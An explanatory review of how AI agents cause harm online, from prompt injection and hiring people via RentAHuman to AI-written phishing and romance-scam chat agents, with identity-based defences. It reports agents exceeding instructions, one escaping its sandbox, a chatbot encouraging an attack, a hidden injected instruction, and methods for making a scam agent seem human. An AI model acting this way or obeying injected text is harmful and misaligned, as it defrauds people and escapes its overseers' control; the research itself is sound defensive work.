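# How AI agents cause harm through digital channels, and defences based on identity

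## What an AI agent is and what accounts allow it to do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. If someone asks about Friday trains to York, a chatbot lists the departures, while an agent with a web browser can go to the rail company's site, choose a train and pay for the seat. An agent can also send messages, log in to accounts, run programs and pay people to do errands, all without a body, and each of these can harm people. Many of the defences that companies, governments and researchers have proposed are based on identity, meaning they try to establish who or what is acting, and for whom, before the action takes effect.

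For years the word "agent" had no settled meaning. The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, emphasises independence, describing systems that make decisions and act on them with limited human supervision. The two definitions cover much the same software, but Willison's has the advantage of naming its parts.

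### The loop

A language model takes in text, and usually images, and produces text. It cannot click anything itself, so an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out its actions. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools for actions such as opening a page, clicking, typing and sending an email. The model replies with one tool and the details of its use, for example a click on the button marked "Search". The harness carries out the request, adds the result to a running record that serves as the agent's short-term memory, and sends the record back to the model for the next request. The cycle ends when the task is done, when the agent needs a decision from a person, or when it reaches a limit that its designers set.

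Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness with its instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment. The environment is the product in which the agent runs and the files and sites it can reach. Much of an agent's power over other people comes from its tools and environment. A model with no email tool cannot send email, however capable it is, and the same agent can reach more on a company laptop than on a private phone.

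Agents also differ in how they read a web page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that work from screenshots, agents that parse the page's code, and agents that use the accessibility tree, a compact outline of the page's buttons, links and text boxes. This matters for security because page code can contain text that no human visitor would see on the screen.

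### One train ticket

Suppose Ruth tells an agent to get her to York before noon on Friday for no more than £60, and to let a colleague know when she arrives. Ruth is the *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds the accounts it runs on. The *model vendor* is the company that hosts the model and answers the agent's calls over the internet. A *service* is any system on which the agent acts, such as the rail company's website. A *credential* is anything that proves a right to act on a service, such as a password, key or token. Ruth's errand uses four accounts.

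| Step | Account | Credential | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the agent | Ruth's account with the model vendor | Her login there | Her instruction, then every call to the model |
| Check when Friday's meeting starts | Her email and calendar account | An access token that she granted | A request for Friday's entries |
| Sign in to buy | Her account with the rail company | A saved password, or a cookie from an earlier visit | A six-digit code to her inbox |
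| Pay | Her bank account, through her card | The card number, and perhaps her approval in the bank's app | The payment request |
| Finish | Her email and calendar account | The same token | The ticket, and a note to the colleague |

Products already on the market work much like this. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, an agent using a customer's Chrome browser can reach every site she can, including those where she is already signed in, and it gives third parties her name and contact details when a task requires them. With her permission, the browser's password manager will sign the agent in, and Google says the model does not receive the password. This prevents the model from leaking the password, but it does not limit what the agent can do once it is signed in.

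OpenAI lets the user take over its agent's browser when a step needs her, then hand control back. Cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning customer's browser, persist between sessions, so one login can serve many later errands. OpenAI also offers a logged-out mode in which the agent uses no existing cookies, so Ruth's agent could look up the train but not buy a ticket on her account. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes an agent that pauses for the user's confirmation before making a purchase.

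### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

*Authentication* is checking who or what is making a request. The rail company does this when it compares Ruth's password with its records and emails her a code. *Authorisation* is checking what the requester is allowed to do. Ruth's account lets her buy tickets and cancel her own bookings, but not open another passenger's. *Delegation* is when a person or organisation gives an agent a stated part of their authority. Ruth delegated the booking of one journey, on one day, for up to £60.

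She set the £60 limit in a message to her agent, and the rail company never received that message. Her customer account can buy any ticket on sale at any price, so the limit holds only as long as the model follows it.

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else. In *impersonation*, one party receives another's rights and is "indistinguishable" from that other party when it uses them. In *delegation*, the acting party keeps its own identity, and the token can name both parties. An agent that uses Ruth's login is impersonating her, though with her permission. Many tokens are also "bearer" tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them, with no further proof. Login cookies generally work the same way, so a service treats Ruth, her agent and a thief who has copied the cookie alike.

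In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues that true delegation should replace this kind of impersonation. Existing standards already support delegation in simple cases, such as a company's agent using the company's own tools. They work where the agent connects through an API, an interface built for programs, because a token can then carry a narrow permission, such as reading a calendar without changing it. An agent that controls a browser bypasses these permissions by using the interface meant for people.

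Signed permissions could in principle carry Ruth's limit to the rail company along with the request. The American standards project aims at something similar, and Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agent identities from human ones. But they plan to start inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources, which is how a rail company would class Ruth's agent, to a possible later stage.

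### What the rail company can observe

If the agent runs on Ruth's laptop, its requests leave from her home connection, through a normal browser, with her cookie attached. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that many browsing agents use a version of the software underlying Chrome, so they send websites the same generic label as millions of people do. Websites therefore cannot distinguish such agents from human visitors by the label and network address. Some schemes let an agent declare itself, but they are voluntary.

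Agents can sometimes be distinguished from people by their behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a test website where seven agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, with 1,000 trials for each agent, and 56 students did the same tasks. The technical details of the browser were little help when several agents shared them. Their behaviour was more revealing, as some agents pasted whole phrases where a person would type, moved the pointer to a button without crossing the space between, or scrolled in instant jumps. A classifier trained on these habits detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, detected one.

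Kang and colleagues did better still on their own site. Their classifier used behaviour, the timing of requests and the details of how each program opens a connection to distinguish six agents from one another, from people and from conventional web crawlers with 100% accuracy. With only three requests, its F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) was just over 60%.

So the common claim that a service can detect only a valid login describes how most services are set up today, but a determined website could detect more. How much more is hard to judge from these experiments, because they ran on sites the researchers had built and instrumented for the purpose. Wang and colleagues expect that later agents may behave more like people, and operators of older bots have long evaded basic detection by imitating human habits. Even if detection improves, identifying a visitor as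 a particular brand of agent would not establish whether Ruth sent it or what she told it to do.

### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document for the early browsing agent Operator, sorted the risks by whether the user, the model or the website was at fault. This division is still useful because the three cases call for different remedies.

The operator may intend the harm, in which case the agent causes it by doing what it was asked. For example, a ticket tout might tell an agent to buy every cheap Friday seat to York under invented passenger names and resell them at three times the price.

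An agent may also make mistakes or exceed its instructions when its operator means no harm. Ruth's agent finds the £60 fares sold out and buys a £140 non-refundable seat, putting her deadline ahead of the price. To measure how often such errors happen, OpenAI ran its model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo within minutes, but the other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Asking the user to confirm before consequential steps cut the risk by about 90%. The error rate is for a model from January 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones, though the kinds of mistake are still instructive.

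More capable agents can go wrong on a larger scale. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI agent that escaped its sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A US government request for information (Federal Register, 2026) lists this type of risk separately from attacks, noting that a model nobody has tampered with may still pursue the wrong objective or satisfy a goal literally while defeating its purpose.

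In the remaining case, someone else takes control of the agent. *Prompt injection* is text written to make an agent follow someone else's instructions and placed where the agent will read it. Ruth's agent compares fares on a travel blog. The page's code contains an invisible line telling any AI assistant to forward the reader's latest bank email to a certain address, and the agent forwards it. The attack works because Ruth's request and the blogger's line both reach the model as text in its input, and the model cannot reliably identify which one has authority.

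Developers have reduced the problem of prompt injection but have not solved it. On 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of its agent, OpenAI's defences cut the attack success rate from 62% to 23%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic trains its models to spot injections and monitors live traffic for them, but says that its safeguards as a whole "are not a guarantee".

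Chocron and colleagues classify harm from hijacked agents as unintentional because the operator is innocent. This makes sense if the aim is to find and warn the operator. For judging identity checks, though, it helps to separate hijacking from error, because a hijacking has a culprit whom the login doesn't identify. Both of Ruth's mishaps would pass a flawless identity check because the account and card are hers and she did deploy the agent. A £60 limit that the rail company could enforce would have blocked the expensive ticket but done nothing about the email.

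### Hosted models and open-weight models

Several defences depend on where the model runs. A *vendor-hosted* model runs on a company's own computers, and customers send it text over the internet under an account. In the arrangement that Chocron and colleagues describe, the vendor temporarily keeps a log of each call that records the input, output, time and account. The vendor does not see how the operator altered the text before sending it, or what the agent does with the output. The rail company has a record of the purchase, but nothing that connects it to a model account. (A vendor that also supplies the browser, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent, has more evidence.) The vendor can still refuse a request, suspend an account or ask a customer for proof of identity.

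An *open-weight* model is one that lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Its maker therefore cannot oversee its use or withdraw it. The maker also cannot rely on safeguards built into the model. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have tried to make such models resist harmful modification, but that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections. When the tout runs an open-weight model on his own machine, there is no vendor account to suspend and no vendor log to search.

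The two categories overlap, since companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI host open-weight models for paying customers, who have accounts like any others. Whether a vendor's checks apply depends on whose computer runs the model. Chocron and colleagues observe that malicious operators often choose hosted models anyway because these are convenient and the strongest available, though open-weight models are only months behind.

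Ruth's errand used only messages, logins and a card payment. How much harm can an agent do through digital channels like these alone, and which of those harms stop when whoever is acting must be identified?

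## Why the lack of a body does not confine harm to computers

Many people doubt that software can do much harm outside a computer, because it cannot touch anything. A language model cannot pick a lock, drive a van or push anyone down the stairs. It also depends on people to keep its servers running, supply electricity and replace worn-out parts. If an agent starts causing trouble, its operator can stop the program or the model vendor can close the account.

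All of this is true, and it is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon do without people altogether. A system that cannot repair its own power supply would not outlast its repairers for long. But it is a much weaker reason to doubt that agents can cause ordinary harm. If Ruth's agent sends her savings to a fraudster, the transfer takes seconds, and turning the agent off afterwards does not bring the money back. Somebody also has to notice the harm, work out which agent is causing it and want to stop it. A ticket tout can turn off an agent that is buying up seats, but has no reason to because the tout profits from the purchases.

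*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the usual argument that an AI with internet access has the same options as a hacker or a remote employee. For physical tasks, it can pay, trick, blackmail or simply ask someone to help, much as some crime bosses have run their businesses from prison.

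Using only a computer, a person can order chemicals, brief a builder, hire a courier, set up a company and trade shares to pay for it all. A hacker can also empty a bank account, alter a prescription in a pharmacy's records or plant a flaw in software that thousands of firms will install.

### What the reply shows for today's agents

The remote worker in this comparison has a bank account, a phone number, a work history and the patience to pursue a plan for months. An agent has the accounts its operator gave it and any it manages to open or steal. So the reply shows that the routes exist, but how far a present-day agent could follow them without help is an empirical question.

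As early evidence, If Anyone Builds It cites language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The parade shows that people will act on false text, though according to the site the model was not trying to gather a crowd. If Anyone Builds It also cites the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter them, and raises the question of what a smarter system could do if it tried to recruit supporters. The protest is weak evidence for that worry, since those users were defending a product they liked and the model had not organised them.

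Other parts of the argument concern much more capable systems. The site suggests that a sufficiently intelligent AI could take over robots, or might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". The laboratory scenario assumes an AI that knows far more biology than the people helping it. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, argued that an AI with "no actual robotic body" could wreak havoc by manipulating people. His argument rests on the hypothesis that machines will surpass human intelligence, and he wrote that highly dangerous systems of this kind did not yet exist. Evidence from present agents cannot settle claims about such systems.

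Hardware also limits what an agent could do if it escaped its operator's control. The largest models run on many specialised chips with very fast links between them, so they could not run at a useful speed on hacked home computers. An escaped agent would have to rent servers, which costs money and creates a customer account, or break into a data centre and go unnoticed there. Smaller models need only one good machine, and hardware requirements fall as software improves, so this limit will probably weaken. It does not apply to an agent whose operator pays for its computing.

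### Persuading people

Software can have a physical effect by influencing someone who has a body. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a well-documented English criminal case, *R v Jaswant Singh Chail* (2023), which involved a chatbot, not an agent. Chail, a young man with a mental illness, had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika and talked to it at length. On 5 December 2021 he told Sarai that he was an assassin, and it answered, "I'm impressed." He said he planned to kill the Queen, and it called this "very wise". When he doubted that he could get into the palace, it assured him that he could. Police later arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook mistakenly says Buckingham Palace). The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead.

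Sarai had no tools and could only send text to a man who had opened an app with the plan already in mind. The case is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's words can contribute to a physical attack, but not that an AI could talk someone into a crime he had never considered.

Under English law, a person can be held responsible for a crime after giving only slight encouragement to the person who commits it. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal said it is enough for a man to reply "oh goody" when he hears that someone intends to kill his wife. Krook concludes that a human in Sarai's position would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge in Chail's case did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the liability of the company behind it.

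Unlike Sarai, an agent could approach strangers, using deception or threats if its operator wanted, and could offer money.

### Operating connected equipment

Door locks, heating systems, pumps and vehicles increasingly take commands over a network. If Ruth can unlock her front door from her phone, an agent with her login can unlock it too. In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies, opened circuit breakers and cut off power to more than 200,000 customers. No AI was involved, but the attackers sent all their commands over a network.

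This route has two limits. The equipment can do only what its makers built it to do, and the agent needs access that the operator supplied or someone stole. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the first limit is likely to loosen, since software now holds robots back more than hardware does and AI companies may well put their systems in charge of robot fleets. For now, people are far more versatile than any machine an agent could log in to, and many of them can be hired.

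### Paying people

RentAHuman is a website where agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world. The software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026. An agent can connect to it through an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools. The customer posts a task, which the site calls a bounty, and states how many workers it needs and what it will pay each. The site holds the money in escrow until the customer approves the work.

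Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, made the first measurements of this market. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded the 303 publicly visible listings. A prefix on each poster's account number showed which channel the listing had come through. The ordinary website accounted for 204 listings, the API for 52 and MCP for 47. They class the API and MCP as "programmatic" channels, which together accounted for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

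Two coders then read every listing separately, deciding first whether it was relevant to security and then what kind of abuse it involved. They discussed disagreements, and if they still could not agree on a listing's relevance, they counted it as harmless. Mehta and Deshkumar report a kappa of 0.86 for the first decision, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That figure cannot be right, because they also report 24 disagreements, which in 303 listings would limit kappa to about 0.84. Given how rare they found abuse to be, the value would be closer to 0.7, which is still reasonable agreement.

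The coders sorted the abuse into six classes.

| Class | Listings | Median price per worker | Most places in one listing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | 100 | Open new Gmail and Google Voice accounts |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 | Pose as a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | 10 | Phone an organisation and report its opening hours |
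| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 | Follow an account |
| Requests for one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | 1 | "OTP assistance" from someone with telecoms skills |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 | Pass a crypto exchange's identity check through a referral link |

The median price was $25 per worker across all the listings, including harmless ones, after Mehta and Deshkumar removed two joke offers of about a million dollars each, but they describe it as the median cost of abuse. In four of the six classes the median was $13 or less. Plenty of people were willing to do the work. The call for Gmail accounts drew 87 applications and the request for passcode help drew 79. An offer of $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, which looks like recruitment for money laundering, drew 35.

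Reconnaissance, the largest class, is less alarming than it sounds. Seven of its twelve listings came from one automated system that had workers phone a public library to confirm its hours, and another asked for photographs of a glacier with the GPS data attached. One agent asked for someone to bring its own user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona, according to the listing text Krook quotes. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as sending a person to meet someone at an exact time with a particular item. But one listing asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face, which could be dangerous. Mehta and Deshkumar defend the category on the grounds that workers see only the immediate task. A worker asked to check opening hours, for example, would not know whether the customer was updating a map or planning a burglary.

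### Screening the listings

The same paper tests whether simple filters could have caught the abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, using keywords and numerical thresholds, and ran them over all 303 listings. The rules looked for:

- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- payment or contact outside the platform
- requests for passcodes or ways around a login
- demands for confidentiality or impersonation
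- many places at a low price
- paid follows on social media

Together the rules flagged 52 listings, and the coders judged 51 of them abusive and one harmless. The rule about many places at a low price correctly flagged 34 listings and produced the only false flag. The rule about leaving the platform found 18, typically listings that moved the conversation to WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat.

The rules raised only one false alarm in 303 listings, but the test was easy. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after reading and labelling those same listings, and did not test the rules on any others. The coders classed two borderline listings as abusive only when they looked again after the rules had flagged them. Obvious spam did not count as a false alarm. The six classes add up to 35 listings, although the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive ones, and the paper does not explain the other 16. Mehta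 and Deshkumar accept that a careful customer could get past the filters by rewording a request or splitting a large order into small ones.

Still, the rules show that a platform can stop some harm without knowing who the customer is. They apply to the task requested in a listing, so they work equally well whether a person, a script or an agent posted it. Conventional bot detection would have been of little use because the automated posts used valid keys and arrived through channels that RentAHuman had built for them.

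It is unclear how much of the abusive work anyone carried out. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, and customers had filled 295 of them, or 2.4%. The paper mistakenly describes this as 295 of the 303 listings, and one of its tables gives a fill rate of 0.8%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers were getting work without paying. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back. Customers may equally have closed listings they had lost interest in, and a single trial cannot show which explanation is more common.

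### Who was doing the hiring

A programmatic listing need not come from an autonomous agent. Anyone with an API key can write a short script that posts 20 tasks in a row, and someone whose chatbot is connected through MCP can dictate a listing and approve it before it goes out. Conversely, an agent that controls a browser would look like an ordinary visitor to the website. Mehta and Deshkumar call their 32.7% a lower bound, which is fair for posts made with any kind of software, but the share from autonomous agents could be higher or lower.

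There was good evidence of automation, but all of it was as consistent with a simple script as with an agent. In the programmatic channels, 42% of consecutive posts came less than a minute apart, compared with 17% on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings under three different names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings told workers to submit results to 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer using it. Workers could not have reached the customer at that address, so it had probably leaked from a program on the customer's machine.

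For the same reason, the data provide little evidence about agents that exceed their instructions. Mehta and Deshkumar point to an account named "Cursor Agent", after a popular coding tool, which posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the developer's knowledge. They could not rule out that a person was operating the account. They found no agents that an outsider had hijacked by prompt injection, though they think the platform's design makes this possible. The only culprits they could clearly identify were people who intended the abuse.

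Workers could not tell who employed them. The site's customer-type field read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones, and customers could change their display names at will. Someone hired to phone the library could not find out whether a librarian, a start-up or a program would use the answer.

Several observers doubted that agents were hiring anyone. According to The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do 'Meatspace' Tasks*, Chris Benner, who studies technological change at the University of California, Santa Cruz, thought human operators were giving the instructions and paying the workers. The site felt like a gimmick to him. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, saw little difference between it and older gig-work sites and said that "people can use AI to contract services on any website".

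If Wellman is right, the problem is larger than RentAHuman, because closing that site would leave agents free to hire people through others. The abuse also predates RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, a larger share than their rules flagged on RentAHuman.

Journalists who tried the site had little success. Reece Rogers of WIRED offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing, according to his report, which Ars Technica reprinted as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Adi may have written the messages itself, but the errand was publicity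 for a company. A few weeks later, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, the typical job was to hold up a sign in a public place. One man stood at Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing with a sign saying that an AI had hired him to hold it.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. A researcher named Christopher Helm had found RentAHuman's internal data unprotected. Every profile in it showed zero bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This need not contradict the 295 filled places that Mehta and Deshkumar counted, because customers can either book a worker directly or post a bounty, and the booking counter may have covered only direct bookings. Either way, RentAHuman's advertised membership figures are a poor measure of how many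 people it had available for work.

### Later evidence from the platform

RentAHuman is still operating. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile on the start-up investor's website, the founders of the company it backed say their live projects include data collection for AI and robotics firms and an "AI-managed laundromat". RentAHuman's current homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles and invites both people and AI agents to post tasks. Both pages are advertisements, and neither gives the number of completed jobs.

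*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) gives more independent data. On 31 May 2026, YeckehZaare collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Customers had already cancelled 531 of them. Two rival sites were almost empty, both then and when he checked again in August. He removed advertisements and other entries that were not tasks, which left 779 listings. Of these, 72 had a label identifying the customer as an agent or bot, and those 72 were posted under only 20 display names.

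That is about 9%, but it cannot be compared with February's 32.7% to show a decline, because Mehta and Deshkumar counted channels, while YeckehZaare counted labels that customers or platforms had assigned and nobody had verified. In February, none of the programmatic posts had been labelled as agent or bot. YeckehZaare found that 75% of the listings labelled as agent or bot asked for action in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled human, as one would expect if agents hire people for things they cannot do themselves. He treats the differences between the groups as unconfirmed because the agent group has so few customers and 30 of its 72 listings are in one category, research fieldwork.

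His study did not measure abuse, so the February figures are still the only ones on how common it is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, cautions against generalising from them until researchers have repeated the measurement on other platforms and over a longer period.

### Crimes divided into errands

Even a small market for hired workers could serve a customer who splits a crime into parts. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find out everything about another person's daily routine. The agent hires one worker to note when the target leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. As far as the workers know, none of them is following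 or spying on anyone, and only the agent and its user see the results together. A human criminal could do the same, but an agent can write and distribute hundreds of these errands in the time a person needs to write one email.

English law has long treated a person who commits a crime through an unknowing helper as the perpetrator, and the helper as an instrument. This is the *innocent agent* principle, in which "agent" means a human being. Krook illustrates it with *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. By the same reasoning, a worker who watches a front door for a stalker is probably innocent unless they know about the stalking. A worker who suspects it and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty.

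The principle moves responsibility up the chain to whoever gave the orders. Krook's concern is that when an AI agent gives them, there may be nobody there for the law to convict. His introduction sets out three scenarios:

- **The agent goes too far.** A user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring freelancers to register the company and run the meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent has no legal personality.
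- **Nobody knows who the user is.** The user hides behind a false identity or runs an open-weight model that needs no account. Investigators cannot find the original instructions, so they cannot tell whether the agent obeyed them.
- **Agents hire agents.** A user instructs a team of agents to commit a crime, and these recruit further agents and human workers in separate cells, none of which knows the whole plan. If the user intended the crime, the user is liable, but proving it through so many layers may be very hard.

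Liability is easier to settle when a user orders one agent to arrange a robbery. Krook considers that user clearly liable, even if hired workers carry out the whole robbery.

Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 cases. In another ten, liability depends on the party's knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine he finds none. But five of those nine cases concern the AI agent, which no court could convict, so the count overstates the gap in liability. The gap is most serious in the scenarios where the agent goes too far or the user is unknown. In those, a worker who knew about the crime may be the only person a court could convict.

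To close this gap, Krook would make users strictly liable (without proof of intent or negligence) for risks that are common knowledge. He compares them to keepers of dangerous animals, who are liable under Britain's Animals Act 1971 for damage the animals do. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would also be an offence. He would hold developers liable as companies, treating a firm's policies and working practices as evidence of its state of mind, and would add strict liability for harm to society at large. He rejects punishing the agents themselves, since a user could open a new account and start again with an identical one.

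Krook's most questionable proposal is to extend strict liability to the hired workers. This would weaken the protection that the innocent agent principle gives them, even though they know the least about the plan. Krook recognises that when the user is unknown, the police would have a strong incentive to pursue the worker as the only person they can identify. Workers are already more exposed than customers in this market. In YeckehZaare's sample, 241 of the 779 listings required workers to prove their identity, while customers could describe themselves as human without anyone checking.

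## Deceiving, threatening and harassing people by message

People who get a message from a stranger cannot tell who sent it, much as the workers on RentAHuman could not tell who was hiring them. Suppose Ruth receives a text apparently meant for someone called Daniel. She replies that it is a wrong number, the sender apologises warmly, and a month later he is showing her his cryptocurrency profits. Romance-baiting scams often begin this way. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of the trade in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and criminal syndicates had trafficked most of these workers into guarded compounds and forced them to write the messages.

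Someone who harms people by message usually finds a target, gathers facts about them, makes contact, builds trust or fear, makes a demand and collects. A romance scam spreads these stages over months, a fraudulent email fits most of them into a paragraph, and a harasser may never demand anything.

### Finding a target and gathering facts

Workers in the compounds send opening messages in bulk, often from social media or dating profiles set up with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. In the first few conversations, they find out the target's job, family, daily schedule and investment experience. The team drops anyone who seems poor or sceptical, because each remaining target will take up weeks of a worker's time. A language model can hold many conversations at once, in many languages, so an agent's operator has less reason to be selective.

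Researching a target also takes little effort now. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and measured how much new information each additional post provided. The gains tapered off after about ten posts, and they concluded that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 per person. When models wrote emails from these posts, they typically used just one or two real facts, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and invented most of the other names and places.

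Personal details can make a fraudulent email more convincing, but invented ones can give it away. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight fraudulent emails for each of them. The emails had four levels of detail. The lowest used only the person's workplace, and the highest added a colleague's name and a project they shared. With each step up, participants rated the emails about 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that they said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when colleagues would not normally make the request by email.

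Those participants knew that every message was fake. They had also supplied the personal details themselves, whereas an attacker would first have to find the colleague's name. Francia and colleagues therefore give good evidence about which details persuade people, but little about how many would click during a real working day.

### Making contact

*Phishing* is sending messages that pose as legitimate in order to get people to open a link, reveal a password or pay. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one person, which used to take a skilled writer a lot of time.

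*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails written by human experts with emails generated by AI. Among 101 participants divided into four groups, the click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails with a person's help. The automated tool also researched its targets, and its profiles of them were accurate in 88% of cases.

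The 42-point gap between the automated emails and the control is far too large to be due to chance. The tie between AI and the experts is less certain. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, so the true rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. Still, there is no sign in the results that paying a human to write the emails made them more effective.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, reports a much larger field experiment, with about 7,700 recipients. Their system searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message from what it found. These messages had 2.74 times the click rate of traditional phishing, though a heading in *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4. BIFOLD emphasises the price,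 which it describes as next to nothing.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. Meta's AI wrote one of the successful emails, an offer of free coffee, after a prompt that gave the goal as "scam users for money". No group received human-written emails, so the trial cannot show whether AI did better or worse than an ordinary fraudster. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

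All three trials counted clicks. Click rates overstate how many people would lose money, because someone who opens a link may close the page immediately.

Researchers know less about phone calls. *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a paper by Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure, cites earlier work in which voice agents carried out common phone scams from beginning to end. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), volunteers listened to the openings of scam calls, some in human voices and some in synthetic ones. The recordings stopped before the caller made a request, so the experiment could test whether people recognise a synthetic voice but not whether they would comply.

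Criminals already use faked video. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and at least three-quarters described synthetic faces or voices as part of the work, such as face-swapping software used in a brief video call to "verify" the persona. If Ruth grows suspicious and asks the stranger to turn on his camera, she may see a convincing face.

### Building trust

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment on WhatsApp to find out whether software could sustain a friendship. They told participants that the study was about how relationships form online, and that they would chat with two people for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a person from the lead author's university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks,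 and the chats stayed platonic.

Instant replies in perfect paragraphs would soon have revealed that the agent was a chatbot, so its software split long replies into short bursts, added typos, waited a few minutes before answering and went offline at night. It also summarised each day's chat so that the model could refer to it later, and sent a light message if the participant had gone quiet without saying goodbye. The agent forgot a participant's name at least once, but excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" were enough to explain away such lapses.

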